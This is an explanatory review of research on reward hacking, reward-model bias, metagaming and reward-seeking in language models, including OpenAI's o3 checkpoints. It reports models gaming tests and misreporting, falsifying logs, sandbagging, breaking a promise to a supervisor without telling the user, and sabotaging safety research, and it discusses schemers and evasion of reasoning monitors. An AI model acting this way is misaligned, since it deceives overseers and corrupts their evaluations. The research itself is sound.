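OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an unplanned case in which ChatGPT developed a verbal habit. After the release of GPT-5.1, its use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was even larger with GPT-5.4. A "Nerdy" personality that users could choose, which instructed the model to be playful, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Responses with this personality mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

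OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. It compared answers to the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin", and the answers with either word scored higher on this reward in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. OpenAI did not publish how much higher they scored. A creature metaphor is not dishonest in itself, but a model that tried only to answer well would have missed this extra reward.

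The reward applied only when the Nerdy personality was switched on. But as mentions of goblins rose with that personality during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. A model that accurately predicted its evaluator would have had no reason to mention goblins when the personality was off. OpenAI also found many creature words in the example answers used to train GPT-5.5. Developers often reuse a model's answers as training examples, so a rewarded habit can spread to later models that never receive the original reward.

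OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and goblins appeared more often in its output than in GPT-5.4's, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, to suppress mentions of goblins.

### Length, layout and confidence in real reward models

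Real reward models have biases that a habit could exploit in the same way. Fein and colleagues, who found a preference for plain wrong answers over hedged ones, tested the same five reward models for length bias. For school mathematics questions, they compared a wrong answer with a correct answer of similar length, then with a padded version of the correct answer nearly three times as long. The oldest reward model did no better than chance when the lengths were similar but usually chose the correct answer once it was padded.

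Several newer reward models had the opposite bias and were less likely to choose the correct answer when it was long. Their developers had selected training data to remove the old preference for length and apparently overcorrected. Padding would therefore raise a model's score with one evaluator and lower it with another, but a model trained with only one of them could learn from its rewards whether to pad its answers.

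All five reward models were also sensitive to the order of the answer options, with deviations of 2% to 28% between positions. Their scores correlated weakly (about 0.1 on average) with how closely a text matched the style of particular language models. For some styles, the correlation had a magnitude of 0.2 to 0.4.

Layout can also matter. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) studies five style biases, including length and the number of paragraphs. In *BiasReducer* (2026), Liu, Miao and colleagues tested five reward models on comparisons in which people had preferred the shorter or plainer answer. The reward models agreed with people only 32.8% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. These comparisons were chosen to set style against people's preferences, so the figure doesn't measure the error rate in ordinary use. But it shows that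 an honest model could lose reward for a good answer just because it was plain.

Language models used as judges have similar weaknesses. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that even strong judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were highly susceptible to several biases. *BiasScope* (2026) added misleading features to answers and tested judges on 1,178 of the resulting comparisons. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, chose the wrong answer in 74.7% of them, while the most robust judge did so in 20.4%. The test was designed to provoke mistakes, so these rates are also higher than a developer should expect in normal training.

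### How far corrections help

Many reward models calculate a score by multiplying a list of internal activations, h, by a list of weights, w, and adding up the results. Liu and colleagues reduce a bias by changing only the weights. They first find the direction C in which the activations tend to move as an answer becomes, for example, longer. The new weights are

w′ = w − λ · (w·C / C·C) · C,

where λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose there are two activations, with weights of 2 and 1, and that length affects only the first. At λ = 1, the new weights are 0 and 1, so length no longer changes the score. But if useful detail also raises the first activation, the reward model stops rewarding that too.

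The method selects which biases to correct for each new dataset without needing labels that show which answers people prefer. The table gives the average accuracy of the five reward models on three tests designed to expose bias.

| Test | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict (people preferred the shorter or plainer answer) | 32.8% | 50.8% |
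| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 73.9% |

The largest improvement brought the reward models only to about the level of guessing.

A correction can also look more successful than it is. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) retested a published method that adjusts scores for length. Across all prompts, it reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five corrected reward models favoured shorter ones, and three of those four had a stronger length bias than before. Comparisons within a prompt matter more for training, because common algorithms reward an answer for scoring higher than other answers to the same prompt.

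Fein and colleagues' method, which removes a bias from the activations, did better on this measure, reducing the average size of the correlation within prompts from 0.10 to 0.04. But it could not remove the preference for agreeing with users' mistakes without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right.

Even a correction that works as intended can increase the reward for exploiting another bias. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a reward that deducted points for every token in an answer. With the penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, while its multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Training without the penalty caused neither the rise in confidence nor the fall in accuracy.

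Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that expressions of doubt add length and reward models already mark them down, so a length penalty further discourages them. Shorter answers may also have left less room to work out the facts, which could account for part of the lost accuracy. Whatever the cause, the length correction made the model less reliable about its own uncertainty.

They also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem elsewhere. To tell the two apart, developers have to train a model with the corrected reward, or at least use that reward to select answers, and then measure other biases in the results. They surveyed 30 published works on corrections, and none reported all the evidence needed.

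Liu and colleagues' later study did train models with a corrected reward. The average answer from a small Qwen model grew from 274 to 331 words with the original reward model, but to only 285 with the corrected one. Another language model rated the answers from the corrected training as less sycophantic and slightly better overall. But the main results for the trained models don't include stated confidence, the trait that increased under Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty.

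## Whether training turns a reward advantage into a motive

Even if a reward-targeting policy would score higher than an honest one, training may not find it, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour the model already tries. A model that does learn the high-scoring behaviour could want the reward, want something the reward helps it get, or just have habits that earn it.

### Several motives with the same score

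Mallen and Shlegeris compare these possibilities in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They describe a model as a mixture of "cognitive patterns", which are computations that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence during training if the actions it favours earn reward. They count a pattern as a motive if it favours whatever actions it predicts will bring about some result, even one as modest as a closing bracket after every opening one.

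The main example is a coding agent whose reward on each task is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model. Suppose a task has ten tests, one of which passes only if the program gives a wrong result, and the reward model gives an extra half-point to a summary that doesn't mention the problem. An agent that writes correct code and reports the faulty test passes nine tests and misses the half-point. An agent that passes all ten tests and doesn't mention the faulty one scores 1.5 points more. Several motives would lead an agent to behave in this second way.

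| Motive | What the agent does about the faulty test | What it might do after training |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task as intended and report truthfully | Reports it and loses 1.5 points | Continue to do so |
| Get reward for its own sake | Passes it and keeps quiet | Whatever it thinks would be rewarded |
| Gain power for a long-term goal (a schemer) | Passes it and keeps quiet | Seek power when it has a good chance |
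| A patchwork of narrower motives and habits | Passes it and keeps quiet | Depends on the habits, but perhaps much the same as in training |

If the evaluator made no mistakes, the honest agent would also get full marks, which is the tie Cotra described. Evaluator error puts the honest agent behind, but it raises the other three agents' scores equally, so the reward can't show whether an agent is a schemer, wants reward for its own sake or has a set of habits that earn reward.

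Other influences could favour one of these motives. A single motive that applies everywhere may take fewer parameters to represent than many separate habits. Carlsmith's counting argument for scheming is that many different long-term goals would lead to it. Pressure for speed favours habits, which need little reasoning, over scheming. In *Fitness-Seekers*, Redwood Research adds that a schemer needs some computation that makes it stop seeking reward when another strategy would serve its goal better. If training never uses that computation, it may degrade and leave a model that just wants reward. The intended motive may also start with an advantage, because developers describe it to the model and human writing is full of examples of it.

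Mallen and Shlegeris don't quantify these influences, and they don't expect training to produce the highest-scoring motive every time. One that scores slightly lower can survive. Many current models probably finish training without learning some exploits that would have increased their reward, because they never tried them.

The essays use "fitness-seeker" for a model that wants reward or something closely tied to how training selects it. Some fitness-seekers would want a high reward on the current task, while others would want developers to deploy them, even if that meant getting less reward. Developers could try to tell these apart with an "honest test", in which they truthfully offer a model control of its own reward inside an isolated system. A model that wants only immediate reward should accept, even if it expects developers to retrain it afterwards, while one that wants to be deployed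 should refuse. Redwood Research warns that training against whatever these tests reveal could leave developers with models whose motives are harder to notice.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026) describes current models' unintended ways of scoring well (such as writing test answers into programs and playing down problems) as somewhat incoherent but increasingly like fitness-seeking. That is a judgement about behaviour, and a large enough collection of habits could produce much the same behaviour.

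### When a general motive overtakes habits

Each habit covers only some tasks, but a model that reasons about reward can also work out what would score well on an unfamiliar one. The essay *Physics of RL* (2026) turns this idea into a simple mathematical model. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those in which it reasons about getting reward and those in which it doesn't. The average reward is then

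p·s + (1 − p)·l,

where p is the share of attempts that involve reasoning about reward, s is the average reward of those attempts, and l is the average reward of the rest. Both s and l improve with practice, but each improves only through its own kind of attempt. What the model learns on one kind of task can also carry over to others.

When a model trains on a single kind of task, reasoning about reward can beat habits in two ways. It can start with a higher score while the habits improve slowly, or it can start lower and improve quickly enough to overtake them. Training on more kinds of task favors reasoning about reward if that tendency carries over well between tasks and the habits don't.

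A simplified version with invented numbers shows how. Suppose attempts that involve reasoning about reward earn 0.8 points. Habits earn 0.3 points at first but improve steadily, and after 20 rounds of training they also earn 0.8. The model starts by reasoning about reward in 1% of attempts. In each round, training raises the log-odds of this reasoning, ln(p/(1 − p)), by

M · p(1 − p) · (s − l), where M = 1 + c(N − 1).

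Here N is the number of kinds of task, and c is the fraction of each update that carries over from one kind to another. The factor p(1 − p) is tiny when p is tiny, because training has few chances to reinforce reasoning that the model hardly ever uses.

With one kind of task, M is 1 and the log-odds rise by 0.005 in the first round. By the time the habits catch up, the model still reasons about reward in only about 1.05% of attempts. With 100 kinds of task and c = 0.5, M is 50.5. The model then reasons about reward in more than 90% of attempts within seven rounds, long before the habits catch up.

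Training has to include between 40 and 50 kinds of task for the reasoning to reach half of all attempts. If the model starts out using the reasoning in only 0.1% of attempts, training has to include between 400 and 500. The simulations in *Physics of RL* similarly show that the rarer the reasoning is at the start, the more varied training has to be before it takes over.

The result depends on the assumption that habits don't carry over between tasks. If they carried over as readily as reasoning about reward does in this example, they would catch up about 50 times sooner and the reasoning would stay near 1%. Some useful skills do carry over, such as one commenter's example of arithmetic, which helps with many tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward. An intention to do each task properly could be just as general. Varied training is therefore a reason to expect general motives, but it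 doesn't favour a dishonest one unless evaluator error gives dishonesty more reward than honesty.

The essay describes some of its own assumptions as unrealistic. For example, it assumes that the skill a model gains at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help when it does think about reward. It also ignores penalties for long reasoning. The commenter who mentioned arithmetic also objected that if reasoning about reward only works on top of ordinary skill at each task, training might gain more by improving that skill. The essay proposes testing the theory on small language models in which experimenters control how much the reasoning helps and how well it carries over.

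### Training reinforces what a model tries

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that a model that gets high reward in training need not want reward. In his example, a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. When the reward arrives, the robot's computations are probably about rubbish, so the reward strengthens those computations. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no particular reason to press it, because training has never reinforced a plan to get reward.

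Turner also argues that selecting for reward doesn't select only for wanting reward. If a robot gets reward for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes but didn't make that their main aim.

The argument about red objects works only when pursuing the goal also earns the reward. When an evaluator makes a systematic error, an agent can get the reward without doing the task, and training then favours motives that track the reward. But such a motive could be to pass every test or please the reader, rather than to get reward. Turner's objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that training will produce a model that values reward above all, but a much weaker reason to expect that the model will be honest.

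He also defines "reward optimizer" strictly, as a model that reliably chooses getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting reward. Many models that tell raters what they want to hear would not meet this definition.

Turner noted two possible complications in 2022. The first was that a broad range of tasks, from solving mazes to writing sonnets, might all reinforce thoughts about reward, while each task reinforced its own skills only narrowly. *Physics of RL* later modelled this effect. The second was that he hadn't analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a language model. Such a model has read about reward and may already reason about it, and training could then reinforce that reasoning. Cotra thought a model might start maximising reward almost immediately for this reason. Turner has since accepted that language models make reward-seeking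 more likely than he had thought, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't make reward itself their main aim. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern disagreed with him more broadly, arguing that reward is the target for a wide range of algorithms.

How often a model tries something can matter more at first than how well it pays. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* shows this with a model that can fail a task, attempt it faithfully or use a hack. Faithful attempts succeed 80% of the time, so they earn 0.8 points on average, while the hack always earns 1. Each update is proportional to

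probability of the action × (its reward − the average reward).

Suppose the model fails in 90% of attempts, works faithfully in 9% and hacks in 1%. The average reward is 0.082. The push towards each behaviour is its frequency times the amount by which its reward exceeds that average. This is 0.09 × 0.718, or about 0.065, for faithful work and 0.01 × 0.918, or about 0.009, for hacking. The push towards faithful work is about seven times as large because the model does it nine times as often, even though its reward is lower.

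Once 99% of attempts are faithful and 1% are hacks, the average reward is 0.802. Faithful work then earns slightly less than average, so training starts to favour the hack. In this simple model, the hack always replaces faithful work if training continues long enough. In real training, an algorithm learns from a limited number of attempts, so chance also matters. A few lucky hacks early on can push an AI model towards hacking, and a model that never happens to try the hack can finish training without learning it.

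Geodesic also simulated two motives that produce identical behaviour in training but opposite behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Whichever motive was more common at the start came to dominate. The training results looked the same in every run, so a developer could not have told from the scores which motive was becoming dominant.

### Honesty as the simpler or earlier lesson

Some people expect training to favour honesty because an honest model needs only one account of the world, while a deceptive one has to keep track of both what is true and what it tells people. Cotra thought this advantage would matter only if honesty earned almost as much reward as deception. People find elaborate lies tiring, but she pointed out that they still lie when they have enough to gain, as undercover agents do when their lives depend on it.

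Her answer therefore depends on the size of the reward advantage, which varies widely between the cases measured so far. The web-search agents that copied forbidden answers gained more than half a point per question, while GPT-5-mini gained about 0.058 by guessing. If dishonesty earns more reward on only a few tasks, a model might learn a few dishonest habits and remain honest elsewhere. Mallen and Shlegeris similarly suggest that the intended motive could keep most of its influence while minor unintended motives lead the model to the remaining reward.

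Another hope is that models learn honesty early. A weak model that tries to cheat will often get caught, so it might develop a general aversion to cheating before it is skilled enough to get away with it. Most children learn not to steal in much the same way, and as adults they don't constantly look for chances to do it. Cotra argued that early training could equally instil some other attitude that happened to go with good results, such as curiosity, and that a model that had read about reinforcement learning might not start out as impressionable as a child. She also doubted that an early aversion would survive consistent and substantial rewards for deception.

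Geodesic's results partly support both sides. With a good start, the model learned to work faithfully first, but that didn't last indefinitely. The early lesson lasts much longer if it stops the model from trying to cheat at all. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a model that gives up an exploit after a few early penalties and never discovers that a subtler version would have been rewarded. Cotra's doubt is most convincing when training is long and the model keeps experimenting.

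Cotra also thought it risky to assume that training powerful enough to produce a transformative model would fail to find a strategy that consistently got more reward. This worry is reasonable for very long training. Current models never try some exploits that would increase reward, so training can miss such strategies, but that doesn't show it will miss the dangerous ones.

### What training reinforces besides the answer

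A model may become more inclined to cheat even without evaluator error. In a 2025 experiment reported in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues gave a model programming problems with a faulty test and a prompt that encouraged it to exploit such tests. They removed every answer that did so, then trained the model on the remaining answers without the encouraging prompt. Although all the final answers in the training data were honest, the trained model hacked tests more often, even on problems of the same kind.

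The likely reason is that the answers included the model's reasoning. The model mentioned a test in half of the answers, said it intended to pass the tests in 32%, and recognised that a test was wrong in 20%. Training on honest solutions therefore also taught the model to think about tests. An evaluator that checks only final answers could reinforce the same kind of thinking, even if its verdicts are accurate. But the experimenters had prompted the model to produce unusually suspicious reasoning, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect.

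Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) found that how a model interprets an exploit can also matter. The researchers taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those exploits worked. The model learned to cheat and began to misbehave in other ways, such as trying to sabotage safety research. When the researchers repeated the training but told the model in the prompt that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%.

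This technique is called inoculation prompting. The evaluator was just as easy to exploit and the model exploited it just as much, so cheating still had a reward advantage, but it no longer went against the instructions. In the coding example, an agent told to pass every test, including faulty ones, can get all ten points by following its instructions, so it no longer needs a motive that disregards what developers want. The prompt would have to cover the misleading summary too, or the agent would still gain half a point by disregarding its instructions.

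Later work found that the unwanted behaviour can return. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński et al., 2026) tested models trained on narrow sets of harmful examples. Inoculated models looked well behaved without the special prompt, but misbehaved when the prompt or a paraphrase of it was used again. Mixing harmless examples into the training data, or training on them afterwards, could leave the same problem.

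The trigger doesn't have to match the original prompt exactly. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt brings back more of the behaviour when it puts the model in an internal state closer to the one the inoculation prompt produced. This similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than similarity in wording did. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word to mark situations in which misbehaviour was expected. Every tested prompt containing that word increased misbehaviour, and a prompt that negated the original instruction often did too. The model had apparently learned to react more to the word than to the sentence's meaning.

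A developer could try to remove the trigger with more training. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a method that trains an inoculated model to give the same answers with the special prompt as it gave without it. Azarbal and colleagues propose preventing the problem through "recontextualization". They generate answers with a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then train the model as if it had given those answers to a more permissive prompt, so that it practises behaving well even when the prompt allows misbehaviour.

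## OpenAI's o3 training run: behaviour that follows beliefs about the grader

OpenAI trained o3, a reasoning model it released in 2025, with reinforcement learning to make it more capable before giving it any safety training. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research later studied checkpoints (saved copies of the partly trained model) from this stage. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, March 2026) reported that the model had reasoned more and more about how graders would score it. In July, a larger group from the two organisations reported that its behaviour had also come to depend more on what it believed a grader would reward. This was a production run, unlike the experiment in which researchers taught a Claude model about 52 invented biases and deliberately trained it to exploit them.

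### Reasoning about the score

Schoen and Nitishinskaya borrow the word "metagaming" from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. A language model metagames when it reasons about feedback or oversight that is not part of its task's scenario. In one evaluation, the model was given a programming task that was impossible as specified, and it speculated about hidden tests that might run after it submitted its work and whether they would catch its workaround. This counts as metagaming even if the model guesses wrong or never decides whether it is being trained or tested.

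In one kind of metagaming, the model wrote that it was probably in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The share of attempts with such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests, although this stage of training had not included any alignment tasks. The share stayed at zero on capability tests. Metagaming in general rose on both kinds of test, according to an automated monitor that read the model's written reasoning.

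The model did not get significantly better at telling tests from real use when researchers asked it directly, so it may only have become more inclined to think about tests. Longer reasoning does not explain the change either. In Log Falsification, which tests whether a model will falsify records to avoid a penalty, metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

The model's incentives also affected how much it reasoned about being evaluated. In Sandbagging QA, the researchers told the model that OpenAI would not deploy it if it scored above a threshold, which gave it a reason to underperform. The model reasoned much more about being evaluated as training went on. When the researchers reversed the rule, so that a low score would prevent deployment, they found no such increase.

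Some metagaming survived OpenAI's later safety training. The table compares the last checkpoint the researchers studied with the released model. Misaligned actions here mean falsifying the records or deliberately underperforming.

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible Coding Task | 62.1% | 58.3% | – | – |
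| Log Falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Sandbagging QA | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

The large improvement on Log Falsification may mean that the model learned to be honest for the intended reasons, or that it learned to stop writing down its thoughts about oversight. Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still working on a way to tell these apart.

Even the visible reasoning could be hard to interpret. The model increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be judging it. The researchers found these terms only by reading a lot of its reasoning themselves. The model also used "Redwood", apparently after Redwood Research, for almost anything to do with evaluation or deception.

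Metagaming was much rarer in everyday use. The researchers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal Codex conversations and about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. These rates come from different models, so they don't show which product had more of it.

### Few successful hacks

As far as the researchers could observe, successful reward hacking stayed very rare in all the training environments. They also ran some of the tests that had revealed wider misbehaviour in Anthropic's reward hacking experiment, and found no such misbehaviour in this model. In a test where the model could give a safety board a false copy of its survey answers, it misbehaved about as often at the end of this stage as at the start, even though by the end it thought much more about oversight.

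Because so few hacks succeeded, the rise in metagaming is harder to attribute to evaluator error. Thinking about a grader can also help with honest work. A model that works out what a hidden test covers has often worked out what its program needs to do, and a perfectly accurate grader would reward that. Some of the metagaming may also have spread only because it appeared alongside good answers, as thoughts about tests did in the experiment by Azarbal and colleagues.

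But researchers can only count the hacks they notice, and Cotra's argument depends heavily on evaluators' mistakes that nobody catches, so the published figures can't show how much each explanation contributed.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

A model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to why it acts, because the model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it, and what it writes often doesn't lead clearly to what it does. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed the model's beliefs about its grader and observed whether its behaviour changed. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that such beliefs guide what it does. This definition covers both schemers and models that seek reward for its own sake. A shorter account by the same researchers, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling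 Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), distinguishes reward-seeking from metagaming, because a model could reason about its grader at length and then ignore what the grader rewards.

The simplest way to change a model's belief about the grader would be to put it in the prompt. In one trial, a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, while stray data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. But capable models can recognise such a prompt as a test. In other trials, models followed the user or the developer because they suspected that the stated grader was a trap. Their answers looked well behaved, but they might still have been trying to score well with whatever grader they thought was real.

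Højmark and colleagues avoided this problem by training the beliefs into the model. They began with three choices of programming style that have no right answer: whether to build a Python list with a list comprehension (a compact expression) or an ordinary loop, whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether code should recover from errors or stop immediately.

As in the experiment with 52 biases, a language model then wrote documents about an invented world. One copy of the model being studied trained on documents in which OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions while OpenAI's leadership wants loops. A second copy trained on documents with these preferences swapped. Each copy trained on about 4,600 documents about the grader and the same number about the leadership, or about 20 million tokens in total. Both copies then worked on the same programming tasks.

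The researchers limited the documents to what each party preferred. They left out how AI models respond because a copy that read about this might simply have imitated those models.

The main measure is the difference between the two copies. Let f be a feature such as list comprehensions and ¬f its alternative, let G be the grader and D the opposing party, and let R be the share of programs that contain f. Then

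grader gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f).

Suppose the first copy uses list comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%. The gap is +30 percentage points, so the model sides with the grader. If the figures were reversed, the gap would be −30 points and the model would be siding with the leadership. A model that used list comprehensions 70% of the time out of fixed habit would do so in both copies, so the gap would be zero.

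The opposing party is necessary because a model can infer what one party wants from what it learns about another. In an early version of the experiment, the documents described only one party's preference. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required list comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would want to obey the law, and started using them. Likewise, a model that used list comprehensions after reading that graders reward them might have done so because it assumed users wanted them too. Giving the two parties opposite preferences rules out that explanation.

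The researchers compare log-odds when averaging results across tasks, because a share close to 0% or 100% has little room to move. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 60% is as large as one from 90% to about 93%, since both multiply the odds by 1.5.

### The trend over training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, from early to late in the capabilities training. They compared the grader with OpenAI's leadership, with people who use AI to write code, and with an invented European law that they expected to matter little. They also compared those three with one another. Each combination of a pair of parties, a style choice and a direction needed its own copy of the model, or 36 copies of each checkpoint and 144 in all.

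Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader trended upward during training against all three other parties. The gaps between those three changed comparatively little, so the change was specific to the grader rather than a greater responsiveness to authority in general.

Later checkpoints might also have learned the documents better, which would magnify an existing preference for the grader. The researchers examined this possibility and the effect of longer reasoning, and concluded that neither adequately explained the trend. The documents about the grader might also have been more convincing than the others. That could make the gap larger at every checkpoint, but it would not by itself make the gap grow from one checkpoint to the next.

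The increase was clearest on short Python exercises and on a test about keeping a promise. On longer programming exercises, and on tasks that combined code with a moral dilemma, the gap grew against some opponents but was uncertain or slightly smaller against others. The researchers suggest that the models may have recalled the documents less often on those tasks. All this evidence comes from a single training run, so another run at OpenAI, or another company's training, might have a different effect.

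### A promise to a supervisor

Preferences about quotation marks are harmless, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with preferences about honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished by any means. The model then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete its programming task. The researchers counted how often it broke the promise.

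| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The model's belief that the grader rewarded completion doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one.

Learning that the grader rewarded completion hardly changed the late checkpoint's behaviour. It had already broken the promise about as often before it read any of the documents, so it might simply have had a habit of finishing tasks. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty had a strong effect. Both sets of documents praised honesty, but the model still broke its promise when the praise came from the leadership. When the praise came from the grader, the model kept its promise 91% of the time, even though the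 leadership now wanted the task finished.

In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a serious failure. It considered admitting that it couldn't finish, then reasoned that the grader runs tests and that the tests would fail. It made the promise, broke it and did not tell the user. The researchers picked this example for its clarity, so it doesn't show how often the model reasoned this way.

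The pattern also appeared in Log Falsification. The same documents had a small effect on the early checkpoint and a large effect on the late one, whose honesty depended heavily on whether it thought honesty would score well.

### Checks on models with known preferences

The grader gap would mean little if the method found one in every model, so the researchers tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights. They trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On the short Python exercises, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. For example, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points in the grader's favour when users wanted the opposite of what the grader wanted.

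The method worked less well for the version trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on the other three sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this more to that version's training than to the measurement, since the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader and the extra training did move it towards users. That explanation is plausible, but the method still did not recover the intended answer in every case.

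Another check used two openly available models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, that Redwood Research had trained to hack their rewards. The training used reinforcement learning on programming tasks in which the models could edit the files that tested their work, and both learned to do so. None of the documents mentioned editing test files. On the choice between list comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. Redwood had separately formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b had internalised its reward-hacking training more than Kimi K2.5 had.

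Redwood's models are the best evidence from these experiments that evaluator error matters, because their graders had a real flaw and exploiting it earned reward. After learning to exploit it, the models attended more to graders' preferences on unrelated matters, such as how to build a list. But the researchers compared them only with the original models, not with a version trained on the same tasks with files it could not edit, so ordinary reinforcement learning may have caused some of the increase.

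### From belief to reward

The July results support the claim that, over o3's capabilities training, the model's behaviour came to depend more on its beliefs about the grader. Arguments like Cotra's depend on models behaving this way once evaluators make mistakes. A fixed habit could not have produced the results, because the two copies started with the same habits and then behaved differently. The results also fit the theory that varied training favours general motives over narrow habits, though one run can't confirm it.

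The experiment did not measure a reward advantage, because the graders' preferences were invented and the copies received no reward for following them. Højmark and colleagues also did not estimate how many of o3's real training tasks had faulty graders, or how much more reward the model received than an honest one would have.

The results also don't describe the o3 that people used, because these checkpoints came from before its safety training. The unmodified gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI did release, had an average gap of 33 points on list comprehensions, so a released model can still favour the grader's preferences. But that figure measures a choice of coding style in short exercises, and the researchers did not run the honesty experiment on that model.

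### Guessing the purpose of the experiment

Participants in psychology experiments sometimes guess what a study is about and act as they think the researchers want. Psychologists call the cues that prompt such guesses "demand characteristics". On one reading, o3 came to behave like such a participant. Its training data from before reinforcement learning included text about graders and safety tests, so it could guess what a task was for, and reinforcement learning strengthened the guesses that helped it score well. On this reading, o3 need not have been protecting a goal or even seeking reward.

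This is a good explanation of where metagaming could come from, and its predictions differ from those of scheming. If it is right, reasoning about graders should fade when nothing suggests a test, and it should increase mainly as models learn more about how developers train and evaluate them. A schemer should keep pursuing its goal whether or not anything suggests a test. The low rates of metagaming in everyday use fit the first prediction, but they would also fit a model that reasoned about graders without saying so.

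The July results are compatible with this reading, because a participant who tries to please the researchers will also behave differently after learning that they want something else. Such a model would still target reward, whatever its motive, so the reading is much more reassuring about schemers than about honesty.

### Tests that invite thoughts about graders

Other critics put more of the blame on the evaluations. Metagaming means reasoning about things outside the scenario a task describes, but a prompt rarely makes clear where that scenario ends. If someone asks a model to write a program that passes certain tests, thinking about the tests is part of the task. Whether the same reasoning counts as metagaming may depend on what the prompt's author intended, which the model can only guess.

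Schoen and Nitishinskaya include a benchmark question among the cases where the reasons for the model's answer were hard to interpret. The question presented some text and asked the model whether the text was "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior". The model wrote a long, tangled discussion of what the question was for and answered incorrectly. The question seems hard to answer without wondering who wrote it and why, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't regard metagaming as harmful in itself.

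This objection is a good reason to be cautious about counts of metagaming, but it is weaker against the grader gap. Both copies of a checkpoint faced the same scenarios, so a strange scenario alone could not have made them behave differently. Strange scenarios might still have made the grader matter more than it would in ordinary work. Ten of the 14 sets of coding tasks involved a safety dilemma, such as whether to disable a monitor, and the researchers chose them because they expected ambiguous situations to prompt more thought about grading. The mixed results on realistic programming exercises also support the critics, although the clear increase on short Python exercises, which contain no dilemma, counts against them.

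Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. They point out that a model might rely on habits in ordinary conversation and think about graders only when a task resembles its training. If so, a user could find a model cooperative and straightforward when discussing a software design, but the same model might cheat on an automatically scored programming task.

### Grader awareness in Anthropic's models

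Anthropic has found related signs in its own models. Its May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 described growing speculation about graders as the most concerning trend in that model's training. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor of the model's internal activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of the training episodes Anthropic sampled, including some in which neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

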